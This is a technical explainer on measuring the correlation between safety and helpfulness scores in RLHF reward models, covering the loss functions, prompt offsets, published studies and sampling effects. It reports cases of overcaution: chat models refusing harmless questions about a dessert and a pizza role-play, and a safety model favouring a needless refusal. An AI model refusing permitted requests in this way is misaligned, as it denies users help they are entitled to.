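# Correlation between safety and helpfulness scores in reward models

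## How reward models score safety and helpfulness

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer to a prompt. It learns to score from human preferences. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers with high scores.

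Developers usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and many score the two qualities separately. The helpfulness score estimates how well an answer serves the user's request. The safety score estimates how harmless the answer is, with a higher score meaning a safer answer. Across a set of answers, the two scores may rise together, or one may rise as the other falls. The correlation between them measures the direction and strength of this relationship.

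### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, labelled by which is better on a stated criterion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked one of two candidate answers at each turn. On the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest answer. On the red-teaming task they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the chosen answer in the red-teaming data is the worse one. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.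 Its annotators also rated how strongly they preferred their choice, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

A pair says which answer won, and the reward model has to turn many such verdicts into numbers. Most developers do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The derivation in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving every item a hidden positive strength $p$. The probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is then

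$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ gives a score $r$ that can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps. Answer A is "a few days in the fridge" and answer B is "two weeks on the counter." The reward model gives A a helpfulness score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time.

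Training compares that prediction with the label. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, and training pushes the score gap in the opposite direction nearly three times as hard. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Over many thousands of pairs, training produces scores that reproduce the raters' choices as closely as the model allows.

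The scores come from a modified language model. Developers take a pretrained model, called the backbone, and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer, called the head, that outputs a single number. The other layers start with their pretrained weights.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 means that the higher-scored answer has a 73% chance of winning. Bai and colleagues tested such predictions by comparing score gaps on held-out pairs with how often the higher-scored answer had won. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data was slightly under-confident, as the higher-scored answer won somewhat more often than the gap implied. Meta changed the loss so that strongly preferred answers had to win by a larger margin. This made its helpfulness model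 more accurate but also stretches the score gaps, so a gap of 1 in such a model cannot be assumed to mean 73%. Accuracy also depends heavily on how different the two answers are. Meta's safety model matched the annotators' preference on 94% of the safety pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those marked "negligibly better", which is slightly better than chance.

### The prompt offset

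The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add 10 to both rice answers and they score 11.2 and 10.2. The gap is still 1, the prediction is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31. In general, for any number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone,

$$\big[r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

This constant is the prompt offset. Preference pairs cannot determine it because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. It can differ between prompts, say +10 for the rice question and −4 for the next, without changing the loss on any pair. For this reason, Bai and colleagues call preference model scores "not directly meaningful" and used score differences when they tested their models for gender bias.

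Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove the point for any reward model trained on pairs, and show that it does not hold for a model trained by regression to match a separate rating for each answer. A regression loss penalises shifts away from the ratings, so it pulls the offset towards the level of the ratings for that prompt's answers.

They also found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. In the human ratings of the same answers, the figure was about zero. Three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than pairs of answers, so the variation cannot be explained entirely by the pairwise loss leaving each prompt's average score unconstrained.

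The level of a score carries some information. Meta asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that its reward scores tracked the ratings well, although it had trained on pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found something similar on an older dataset, HelpSteer, where human ratings do differ between prompts. They pooled the answers from all prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%, then did the same after subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to its prompt. The subtraction lowered the mean human rating of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The same network scores every prompt, and the level of its scores evidently reflects, to some extent, which prompts got good answers. But the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, and the offsets between prompts still affect any correlation computed across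 prompts.

### Three arrangements

Developers get from preference data to a verdict on both criteria in three ways.

The most direct way to score safety and helpfulness is to train a separate reward model for each. Meta did this for Llama 2, reasoning that the two goals sometimes trade off and that a single model would have to learn to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as judge the answers. DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The two models can differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) builds its helpfulness model on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and its safety model on the 8-billion-parameter version.

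Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models were only partly separate. Both started from pretrained chat models. The safety model trained on a 90/10 mixture of safety and helpfulness pairs, and the helpfulness model's training set included a sample of the safety pairs. The helpfulness model came close to the safety model on Meta's safety test, with 62.8% accuracy against 64.5%. The safety model was further behind on the helpfulness test, with 56.2% against 63.2%.

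A second arrangement puts several heads on one backbone, so the network processes the answer once and outputs several scores. The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026), built for a system that handles images and text, has one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Pragma-VL* trains both heads and the shared backbone to match numerical target scores, then freezes them and trains a third head to combine the two. *ENCORE* (2025) uses the same layout on Llama 3.1 8B, but its heads score different safety rules and none scores helpfulness.

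The remaining option is a mixed-objective reward model, which has a single head trained on helpfulness and safety preferences together. It gives each answer one score, so there is no pair of scores to correlate. Bai and colleagues trained such a model and varied the share of helpfulness data in the training set from 0% to 100%. A model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. They take this as evidence that the two objectives are partly anti-correlated, and suggest that a mixed model may in effect learn to sort prompts into harmful and harmless first and then score the answer accordingly. But the two kinds of data came from different kinds of conversation, so the result does not isolate how the criteria relate on the same answer.

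Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared specialised and mixed reward models more directly in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models on Anthropic's data, training each type three times on each of six small backbones, for 54 models in total. The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. Bai and colleagues had found that larger models handle mixed data better, so these results may overstate the problem for large models.

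### The cost model and its sign

Some developers score harm in place of safety. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and, beside it, a cost model, whose score rises with harm. In the cost model's preference pairs the "winner" $y_w$ is the more harmful answer. Each answer also carries a label $s$ of its own, which is +1 if annotators judged it harmful and −1 if they judged it harmless. The loss for the cost score $C$ has a ranking part and a classification part:

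$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big).$$

The ranking part is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The classification part is small when harmful answers have costs above zero and harmless ones have costs below it. Dai and colleagues explain it by imagining a virtual answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Harmful answers should have a higher cost than this virtual answer, and harmless answers a lower one, so the whole expression is still a Bradley–Terry model with the virtual answer added to the comparisons.

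If a harmful answer has cost 2 and a harmless answer to the same prompt has cost −1, the ranking part of the loss is 0.05 and the classification part is 0.44, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs, giving 5 and 2, leaves the ranking part at 0.05. The total rises to 2.18 because the classification part penalizes the harmless answer for having a positive cost.

Zero therefore separates safe answers from unsafe ones in the cost model, but has no such meaning in the helpfulness model. Dai and colleagues use it as the limit on average cost when they train the policy. The classification part of the loss determines which side of zero a score should fall on, but leaves its exact level fairly free. If every answer to a prompt is safe, shifting all their costs further below zero doesn't increase either part of the loss. Dai and colleagues also added a small term that penalises large scores in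 both models, but set it to zero in the first of their three rounds of training. The cost model put 96% of test answers on the correct side of zero in that round and about 85% in the later two.

The sign of a correlation between helpfulness and safety scores depends on whether safety is scored directly or as a cost, which is higher for more harmful answers. If helpfulness correlates at +0.4 with cost, it correlates at −0.4 with safety, so more helpful answers tend to be more harmful. An upward slope in a scatter plot of reward against cost therefore shows that helpfulness and safety conflict, even though it looks like agreement.

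### What correlation measures, and where the criteria part

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two scores order the answers. One advantage of rank correlation for reward models is that stretching the gaps between scores, as Meta's margin does, doesn't change it as long as the order stays the same. The score correlation is either of these, computed on the safety and helpfulness scores that reward models assign. Researchers can compute it across different answers to the same prompt (the within-prompt correlation) or across all prompts and answers together (the pooled correlation).

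Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and notes the legal risks, while the other is a full and well-organised reply. The full reply is more helpful because it does more of what the user asked, but the refusal is less harmful. The two criteria therefore rank the answers in opposite orders, so for this prompt one would expect a negative correlation between the scores.

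In the rice question, by contrast, A's advice to keep the rice in the fridge for a few days is both more useful and less likely to cause food poisoning. Raters pick A on either criterion, so the two scores should rise together.

A reward model can also introduce a conflict between safety and helpfulness. In an example from Tanwar and Atanasova, a harmlessness-only model scored a refusal above an informative answer to a request about an email, apparently treating the request as a violation of privacy. Their helpfulness-only and mixed models both scored the informative answer higher, the mixed model by a smaller margin. These scores don't show whether careful human raters would have seen any danger in the request.

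A score correlation of −0.4, for example, could come from people's judgements, the sample or the model. People may judge the more helpful answers to be the more harmful ones. The correlation between their judgements of the two qualities is the judgement correlation, and a perfect pair of reward models would reproduce it. The sample may contain many requests like the one about the serial killer and few like the one about rice. Or the network may have introduced the correlation through a shared backbone, the other criterion's training data or offsets that the labels don't determine.

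## What studies have found about the relation between the two scores

The published studies don't establish a strong correlation between safety and helpfulness scores in either direction. In these studies, the two scores conflict when the safest answer is a refusal, but for at least one pair of reward models from 2023, they agree when one answer is clearly safer than the other. Only one of the studies below gives a correlation coefficient, and it compares rankings of whole reward models, not scores of individual answers.

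Some researchers plotted both scores for the same answers. Others trained a model on one criterion and tested it on the other, or compared many reward models by their accuracy on each. These measurements can disagree and still all be correct. Most of the studies date from 2022 to 2024 and describe the reward models of that time.

### Two scores for the same answer

The most direct evidence is a pair of scatter plots in *Llama 2*. Meta scored answers from its safety test set with both its safety and helpfulness reward models, then plotted one score against the other. One plot covers answers that annotators had labelled safe, and the other covers those labelled unsafe. Meta highlights safe answers with high safety scores and low helpfulness scores, and unsafe answers with low safety scores and high helpfulness scores. It does not report a correlation coefficient or the number of answers in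 either group, so the plots show that the scores can conflict but not how often they do.

Splitting the answers by label also makes the overall relation harder to see. The conflict that Meta describes is mostly between safe refusals, which are in one plot, and unsafe full replies, which are in the other. Putting both groups on a single plot would make the points slope downwards. The label also restricts the safety scores within each plot. With a classification term added to its loss, Meta's safety model scored 90.4% of unsafe answers below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 73.0% without it. Because of this narrow range, a correlation computed only among the unsafe answers could differ a lot from the correlation over all the answers.

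Meta gives two examples of disagreement, chosen to illustrate the tension. An answer explaining how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. The criteria plainly conflict in the car example. The Ponzi example is less clear, because the answer is close to an encyclopedia entry and ends with a warning that such schemes are illegal. Some of the apparent conflict there may come from the safety model being too strict.

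Meta reported both scores for several answers to each of three prompts, which is more useful for calculating a correlation. The answers came from versions of its chat model trained with different amounts of safety data. One prompt asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The two answers that supplied jokes scored 0.05 and 0.18 for safety and about 0.65 for helpfulness. The three that opened with a refusal scored above 0.9 for safety and between 0.38 and 0.48 for helpfulness. The Pearson correlation over these five answers is about −0.96.

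Another prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. Five answers accepted in character. The sixth declined and objected to the word "abomination", which the prompt had used to describe pineapple on pizza. This refusal scored 0.70 for safety but 0.04 for helpfulness. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.29 over all six answers and about +0.77 without the refusal.

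On the remaining prompt, about the taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan", the correlation over six answers is about −0.98. As the chat model's share of safety data grew, it became more likely to treat the question as improper. The safety score rose from around 0.5 to 0.92, while the helpfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.07. The question was harmless, so the refusals only made the answers less useful.

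Correlations over five or six answers are very imprecise, and Meta chose these prompts to show the effect of adding safety data. Still, the correlations suggest that a negative within-prompt correlation can depend on whether the sample contains refusals.

Dai and colleagues published a similar plot, with the helpfulness reward on one axis and the cost on the other. The points are test answers from the first of their three rounds of training, coloured by the annotators' safety labels. Unlike in Anthropic's data, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels cover the same answers, so differences between two sets of conversations cannot create the relation. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that Dai and colleagues chose partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. A model that always answered safely would have produced little variation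 in cost for the helpfulness reward to correlate with.

The paper uses the plot to show that the cost model separates safe from unsafe answers into two clusters. It doesn't report a slope or coefficient for the relation between reward and cost, so the plot is weak evidence for the paper's premise that the two objectives inherently conflict.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister project, did comment on the relation. Ji and colleagues collected 30,207 question–answer pairs by giving Alpaca-7B prompts written to elicit harmful replies. Annotators labelled 57% of the pairs unsafe. The team trained a helpfulness reward model and a cost model on nine-tenths of the data and scored the rest. The reward model matched the annotators' helpfulness preferences on 78% of test comparisons, and the cost model gave 96% of the answers a score with the correct sign.

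They then compared the helpfulness rewards of safe and unsafe answers and concluded that the reward is "not significantly correlated with the safe meta-label", the annotators' overall verdict on whether an answer is safe. The cost scores did separate the two groups clearly.

The paper gives no coefficient or test for this claim. It probably means that the two distributions of helpfulness rewards overlapped heavily, rather than "significant" in the statistical sense. With about 3,000 test answers, a correlation as small as 0.04 would pass the usual 5% test.

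Even if the reward has no correlation at all with the safety label, it can still correlate with the cost. Let $R$ be the helpfulness reward, $C$ the cost and $p$ the share of unsafe answers, and let the subscripts $u$ and $s$ stand for the unsafe and safe groups. The covariance of the two scores is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,C) = p(1-p)(\bar R_u - \bar R_s)(\bar C_u - \bar C_s) + p\operatorname{Cov}_u(R,C) + (1-p)\operatorname{Cov}_s(R,C).$$

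The first term compares the averages of the two groups. If safe and unsafe answers have the same average reward, this term is zero, however far apart their average costs are. The other two terms describe how reward and cost are related within each group, and the finding in *BeaverTails* does not constrain them. Among the unsafe answers, for example, detailed instructions for a crime may be both more helpful and more harmful than vague ones. Reward and cost would then have a positive covariance, so helpfulness and safety would conflict.

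Safe and unsafe answers had similar helpfulness rewards, possibly because only some of the provocative prompts forced a choice between being safe and doing what the user asked. Ji and colleagues print a prompt of each kind. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, Alpaca-7B gave a plan, and a safe answer would have done less of what the user asked. Asked how to get rid of homeless people, it took the question to be about ending homelessness and recommended affordable housing and mental health care, which is both safe and responsive. A mixture of such prompts could bring the average difference in reward close to zero, though Ji and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

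The two projects share several researchers, a base model and a source of prompts, and their cost models have almost identical accuracy in the first round, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Preference models tested on each other's data

Bai and colleagues trained models on either helpfulness or harmlessness alone, and these did far worse than chance on the other criterion, which is evidence of a negative relation. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would choose the less harmful answer in about half of the pairs, so one that does much worse has learned something that favours the more harmful answer. However, this compares a model's scores with people's labels for the other criterion, not with a second model's scores.

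To put such results on the scale of a correlation, suppose that a model prefers the same answer as the annotators in a share $a$ of pairs. The share of agreements minus the share of disagreements is

$$a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1.$$

Doubling an accuracy and subtracting 1 gives a score that runs from −1 to +1 and is zero at chance. An accuracy of 34% becomes −0.32, and one of 72% becomes +0.44. Kendall's rank correlation, another measure of how similarly two lists are ordered, works the same way.

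Meta tested several reward models on Anthropic's public data. One of them, SteamSHP-XL, is an older public model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness.

| Reward model | Main training criterion | Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | Helpfulness | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | Helpfulness, with some safety pairs | 72.0% | 71.0% |
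| Meta's safety model | Safety, with some helpfulness pairs | 55.4% | 74.7% |

SteamSHP-XL shows the pattern Bai and colleagues described: it scores the more harmful answer higher in about two-thirds of the harmlessness pairs. Meta's helpfulness model does not show this pattern. On the harmlessness pairs, it does nearly as well as it does on the helpfulness pairs, and almost as well as Meta's safety model.

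The likely reason is that Meta's helpfulness model was trained on some safety pairs, along with public preference data that included Anthropic's harmlessness set. A modest amount of safety data was apparently enough to stop the model from favouring harmful answers. The larger models that Bai and colleagues trained also depended much less on the proportions in the data mixture. The below-chance results therefore come from models trained on only one kind of data, and they don't show that a helpfulness score has to be a poor guide to safety.

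Anthropic's data collection method probably also makes the conflict look worse. Bai and colleagues think that a bare "I can't answer that" was often enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer at each turn, the data contained few thoughtful responses to harmful requests later in the conversation. A model trained on helpfulness learns to prefer full answers to evasive ones, and is then given pairs in which the evasive answer counts as correct. If the less harmful answers had explained the problem and offered something useful, a helpfulness model might have preferred them more often.

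Meta's own test pairs give the best evidence of agreement between the two scores. On the safety pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", the helpfulness model agreed with them 89.9% of the time, close to the safety model's 94.3%. Both models must then have been right on at least

$$94.3\% + 89.9\% - 100\% = 84.2\%$$

of these pairs, so they put the same answer first at least that often. On the scale above, this is an agreement of at least +0.68 between the two scores on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It would be hard to reconcile with a general conflict between Meta's two models.

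The result covers only the clearest safety pairs, and the same calculation shows almost nothing about the rest. Across all safety pairs, accuracies of 64.5% and 62.8% guarantee only that both models were right on at least 27.3% of pairs. On helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%, so they disagreed on at least 16% of pairs. Each model had also trained on some of the other's data, which would tend to increase their agreement. A strong positive relation for the clearest safety pairs is compatible with the corners in Meta's scatter plots, because the plots highlight individual answers, many of which may come from pairs that annotators found harder to separate.

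### Reward models with several heads

The correlation between safety and helpfulness scores is easy to compute for a reward model with a separate head for each, but researchers who build such models have mostly reported model accuracy.

One recent paper assumes a positive relation between heads. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on one backbone. One learns from ordinary preference pairs and gives an overall score $r_s$. The other learns from ratings and gives scores for several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. They prove that the average attribute score $r_m$ has a floor that depends on the overall score:

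$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

The constant $c$ is non-negative only if the attribute scores, taken together, correlate positively with the overall preference. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because people usually give higher total ratings to the answers they prefer. They interpret the result as guaranteeing that an answer with a high overall score also has respectable quality on the attributes.

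This doesn't transfer to safety for two reasons. First, the attributes they discuss are all aspects of a good answer to an ordinary request. Second, the condition concerns the sum over attributes, so with five helpfulness-like attributes and one safety attribute, it could hold even if the safety score fell while the others rose. The error term $\varepsilon$ can also be large enough to make the floor meaningless, so the inequality would not imply a correlation even for the attributes it covers.

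### Rankings of whole reward models

The only published coefficient comes from *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They collected 2,134 prompts asking for help and 1,021 meant to elicit harmful replies, most of them from real conversations. Fourteen language models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness or harmlessness, depending on the prompt. The researchers used these scores to build more than 18,000 preference pairs, along with a harder "best-of-N" test, in which the reward model must rank one good answer above every answer in a list of worse ones. On a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choice 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness.

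Zhou and colleagues tested 19 reward models, including general chat models prompted to act as judges. They ranked ten of the strongest on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, came first of the ten on the best-of-N test for helpfulness and last on the one for harmlessness, while GPT-4o came seventh on helpfulness and first on harmlessness. The researchers conclude that models good at judging helpfulness tend to be worse at judging harmlessness, and suggest that this reflects a real conflict between the objectives.

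The coefficient is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which for ten models requires a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 in size. It also depends on which test is used to rank the models. The published figure matches the best-of-N rankings, but ranking the same ten models by their accuracy on pairs gives about +0.35. Two of the ten, both versions of Skywork-Critic, have exactly the same accuracy on the two harmlessness tests, which looks like a mistake in the table. Without them, the pairwise correlation is about −0.29.

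Across all 19 models, accuracy on helpfulness pairs and accuracy on harmlessness pairs have a Pearson correlation of about +0.70, presumably because larger and better-trained models do better at both. Much of this correlation comes from the weakest models, such as Llama 2 70B Chat, which are near the bottom on both tests.

Choosing only the strongest models can make the correlation negative even where no trade-off exists. Suppose that skill at judging helpfulness is unrelated to skill at judging harmlessness, and that a researcher keeps the models with the highest total score. A model that is mediocre on helpfulness will be kept only if it is very good on harmlessness, and vice versa. The two scores will then be negatively correlated among the selected models, though not in the full set. Zhou and colleagues chose their ten models for strong overall performance, so at least part of the −0.57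 probably comes from the selection.

The harmlessness test also rewards some helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues designed its labels to reflect more than whether an answer refused, so one harmless answer could beat another by being more useful. They also told the chat models acting as judges to consider both harmlessness and helpfulness on this test. Both choices would tend to make judges that score well on one criterion score well on the other.

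ArmoRM, one of the 19, is a reward model with heads for safety and for several aspects of helpfulness. It picked the right answer on 78.7% of the helpfulness pairs and 66.3% of the harmlessness pairs. These figures don't measure how its safety and helpfulness heads relate, because accuracy compares a model's choices with the labels, not one head with another. Even if a model got every pair right on both tests, its two scores could move in opposite directions on a request such as the one about becoming a serial killer.

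## How the mix of prompts and answers changes the correlation

Safety and helpfulness scores from the same two reward models can correlate positively on one sample and negatively on another, depending on which prompts and answers the sample contains.

### Within prompts and between prompts

The covariance of two scores splits exactly into a part that comes from differences among answers to the same prompt and a part that comes from differences between prompts. Let $H$ be the helpfulness score, $S$ the safety score and $X$ the prompt. The law of total covariance is

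$$\operatorname{Cov}(H,S) = \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(H,S \mid X)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(E[H \mid X],\, E[S \mid X]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

The within-prompt part is the covariance between helpfulness and safety scores across answers to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. The between-prompt part is the covariance between each prompt's average helpfulness and average safety scores. Variance splits the same way, since it is the covariance of a score with itself.

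Suppose half of the prompts are benign and half are harmful. Answers to benign prompts average 2 on both safety and helpfulness, and answers to harmful prompts average −2 on both. Among answers to the same prompt, each score has a variance of 1 and the correlation between the scores is −0.5, so more helpful answers tend to be less safe.

Over the whole sample both scores average zero, and each prompt's averages lie 2 away from zero in the same direction. The covariance of the averages is therefore $\tfrac12(2 \times 2) + \tfrac12(-2 \times -2) = 4$, and the variance of each average is also 4. Adding the parts gives

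$$\operatorname{Cov}(H,S) = -0.5 + 4 = 3.5, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(H) = \operatorname{Var}(S) = 1 + 4 = 5,$$

so the pooled correlation is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. A researcher who pools the answers will find that safety and helpfulness agree strongly, and one who compares answers to the same prompt will find that they conflict. Neither has made a mistake in the calculation.

The pooled figure also changes with the proportion of harmful prompts, even if everything else stays the same:

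| Share of harmful prompts | Pooled covariance | Variance of each score | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1% | −0.34 | 1.16 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| 3% | −0.03 | 1.47 | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 2.44 | +0.39 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 5.00 | +0.70 | −0.50 |

About one harmful prompt in thirty is enough to hide the conflict completely.

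Simpson's paradox occurs when a relation within groups disappears or reverses once the groups are combined. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found a close parallel in machine translation, where accuracy and fluency correlate positively over a whole corpus but trade off among translations of the same source segment. They suggest measuring the relation at the level of the segment, which corresponds to the prompt here. Pooling can also push a correlation down. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that, under certain conditions, the probability a language model gives to a text correlates positively with the text's quality across individual texts but negatively across whole corpora.

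### Where the prompt averages come from

In the worked example, the pooled correlation is positive only because of the prompts' average scores, which preference pairs don't determine. Suppose the helpfulness model adds 8 to the score of every answer to a harmful prompt. The averages for harmful prompts move from (−2, −2) to (6, −2), but the gaps between answers to the same prompt don't change, so the predictions and the training loss don't either. The within-prompt correlation stays at −0.5, while the between-prompt covariance becomes −4 and the pooled correlation falls from 0.7 to −4.5 / 5 = −0.9.

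In a model trained on pairs, the offset depends on how the network generalises. The same weights score every prompt, so any feature of the prompt or answers that changes the score also affects the offset. If a network sorts requests into harmful and harmless before scoring the answers, as Bai and colleagues suggest a mixed model may do, it could easily give the two groups different average scores. But the preference labels don't determine which group should score higher or by how much.

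The cost model of Dai and colleagues is better grounded because its loss includes a classification term. If most answers to harmful prompts are harmful, those prompts get negative average safety scores (costs with the sign flipped) and benign prompts get positive ones, as in the worked example. With this term, adding 8 to the safety scores of all answers to harmful prompts would increase the loss.

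Replacing the safety model with a cost model would anchor the safety score, but the same reversal could still happen because the helpfulness model's offsets remain unconstrained. In the example, the shift of 8 affected only the helpfulness scores.

Annotators could tie the offsets in both scores to human judgement by comparing answers to different prompts on both safety and helpfulness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows comparisons across prompts. It also shows that, if the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, answers to different prompts have larger score gaps on average than answers to the same prompt, which should make the labels more reliable. However, annotators may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is more helpful than a good explanation of a tax form.

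### How much of the variation lies between prompts

The offsets matter because a large share of the variation in reward models' scores is between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this share was 34% to 64% on HelpSteer2. On the older HelpSteer data, it was 45% to 65% for all eighteen scoring models they tested and 26% for the human ratings.

Two recent chat models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also served as judges that rated answers directly. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 46% and 50% of the variation in their ratings, respectively, so the pattern is not confined to dedicated reward models.

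Annotator error could explain part of the gap between models and people. One annotator rated each HelpSteer answer, and their errors add variation within prompts, which lowers the share of variation between prompts. Correcting for this raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on the assumed reliability of a single annotator. The top of that range overlaps with the models' shares.

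The correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2 because the human share is already about zero. But Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked HelpSteer2's annotators to rate the two answers to a prompt in succession so that the ratings would reflect the difference between them. This may have encouraged annotators to grade the answers against each other and ignore how good both were. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the two datasets also differ in their raters and in the source of their answers, and that they can't separate these effects.

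Some of the variation in scores between prompts comes from the answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. But this clustering had little to do with quality. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average model score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

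Prompt length could also affect the correlation. On single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, all of the released scoring models gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. If a safety model also scored answers to long prompts lower, those answers would tend to get lower scores on both criteria, which would raise the pooled correlation for a reason unrelated to safety or helpfulness.

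Dividing the covariance split by the standard deviations of the two scores shows how large the effect can be. Let $b_H$ and $b_S$ be the shares of variance that lie between prompts, $\rho_W$ the within-prompt correlation and $\rho_B$ the correlation between the prompts' average scores. The pooled correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{(1-b_H)(1-b_S)}\;\rho_W + \sqrt{b_H\, b_S}\;\rho_B.$$

In the worked example both shares are 0.8, and the formula gives 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.7. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured helpfulness but not safety, so any figure for the safety share is an assumption. If it equals the helpfulness share and the within-prompt correlation is −0.5, the pooled correlation could be anywhere in these ranges:

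| Share of variance between prompts | Lowest pooled correlation | Highest pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | −0.67 | +0.01 |
| 50% | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 64% | −0.82 | +0.46 |

Over most of the range that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found, the prompt averages could therefore decide whether the pooled correlation is positive or negative.

### Which answers are in the sample

The choice of answers also affects the within-prompt correlation. Refusals tend to score high on safety and low on helpfulness, while full replies to harmful requests tend to do the opposite. The gap between these two groups adds a negative term to the covariance, proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of refusals. That factor is 0.25 when half of the answers are refusals and about 0.02 when 2% or 98% are. In a small example from *Llama 2*, the correlation for the pizza prompt rose from −0.29 to +0.77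 when the one refusal was left out.

A policy that is already safe also produces answers with a narrower range of safety scores. Statisticians call the effect of this on a correlation range restriction. Suppose that the average helpfulness at each level of safety stays the same, as does the scatter around it, but the standard deviation of the safety scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its earlier value. If the relation is a straight line, a correlation of $r$ becomes

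$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

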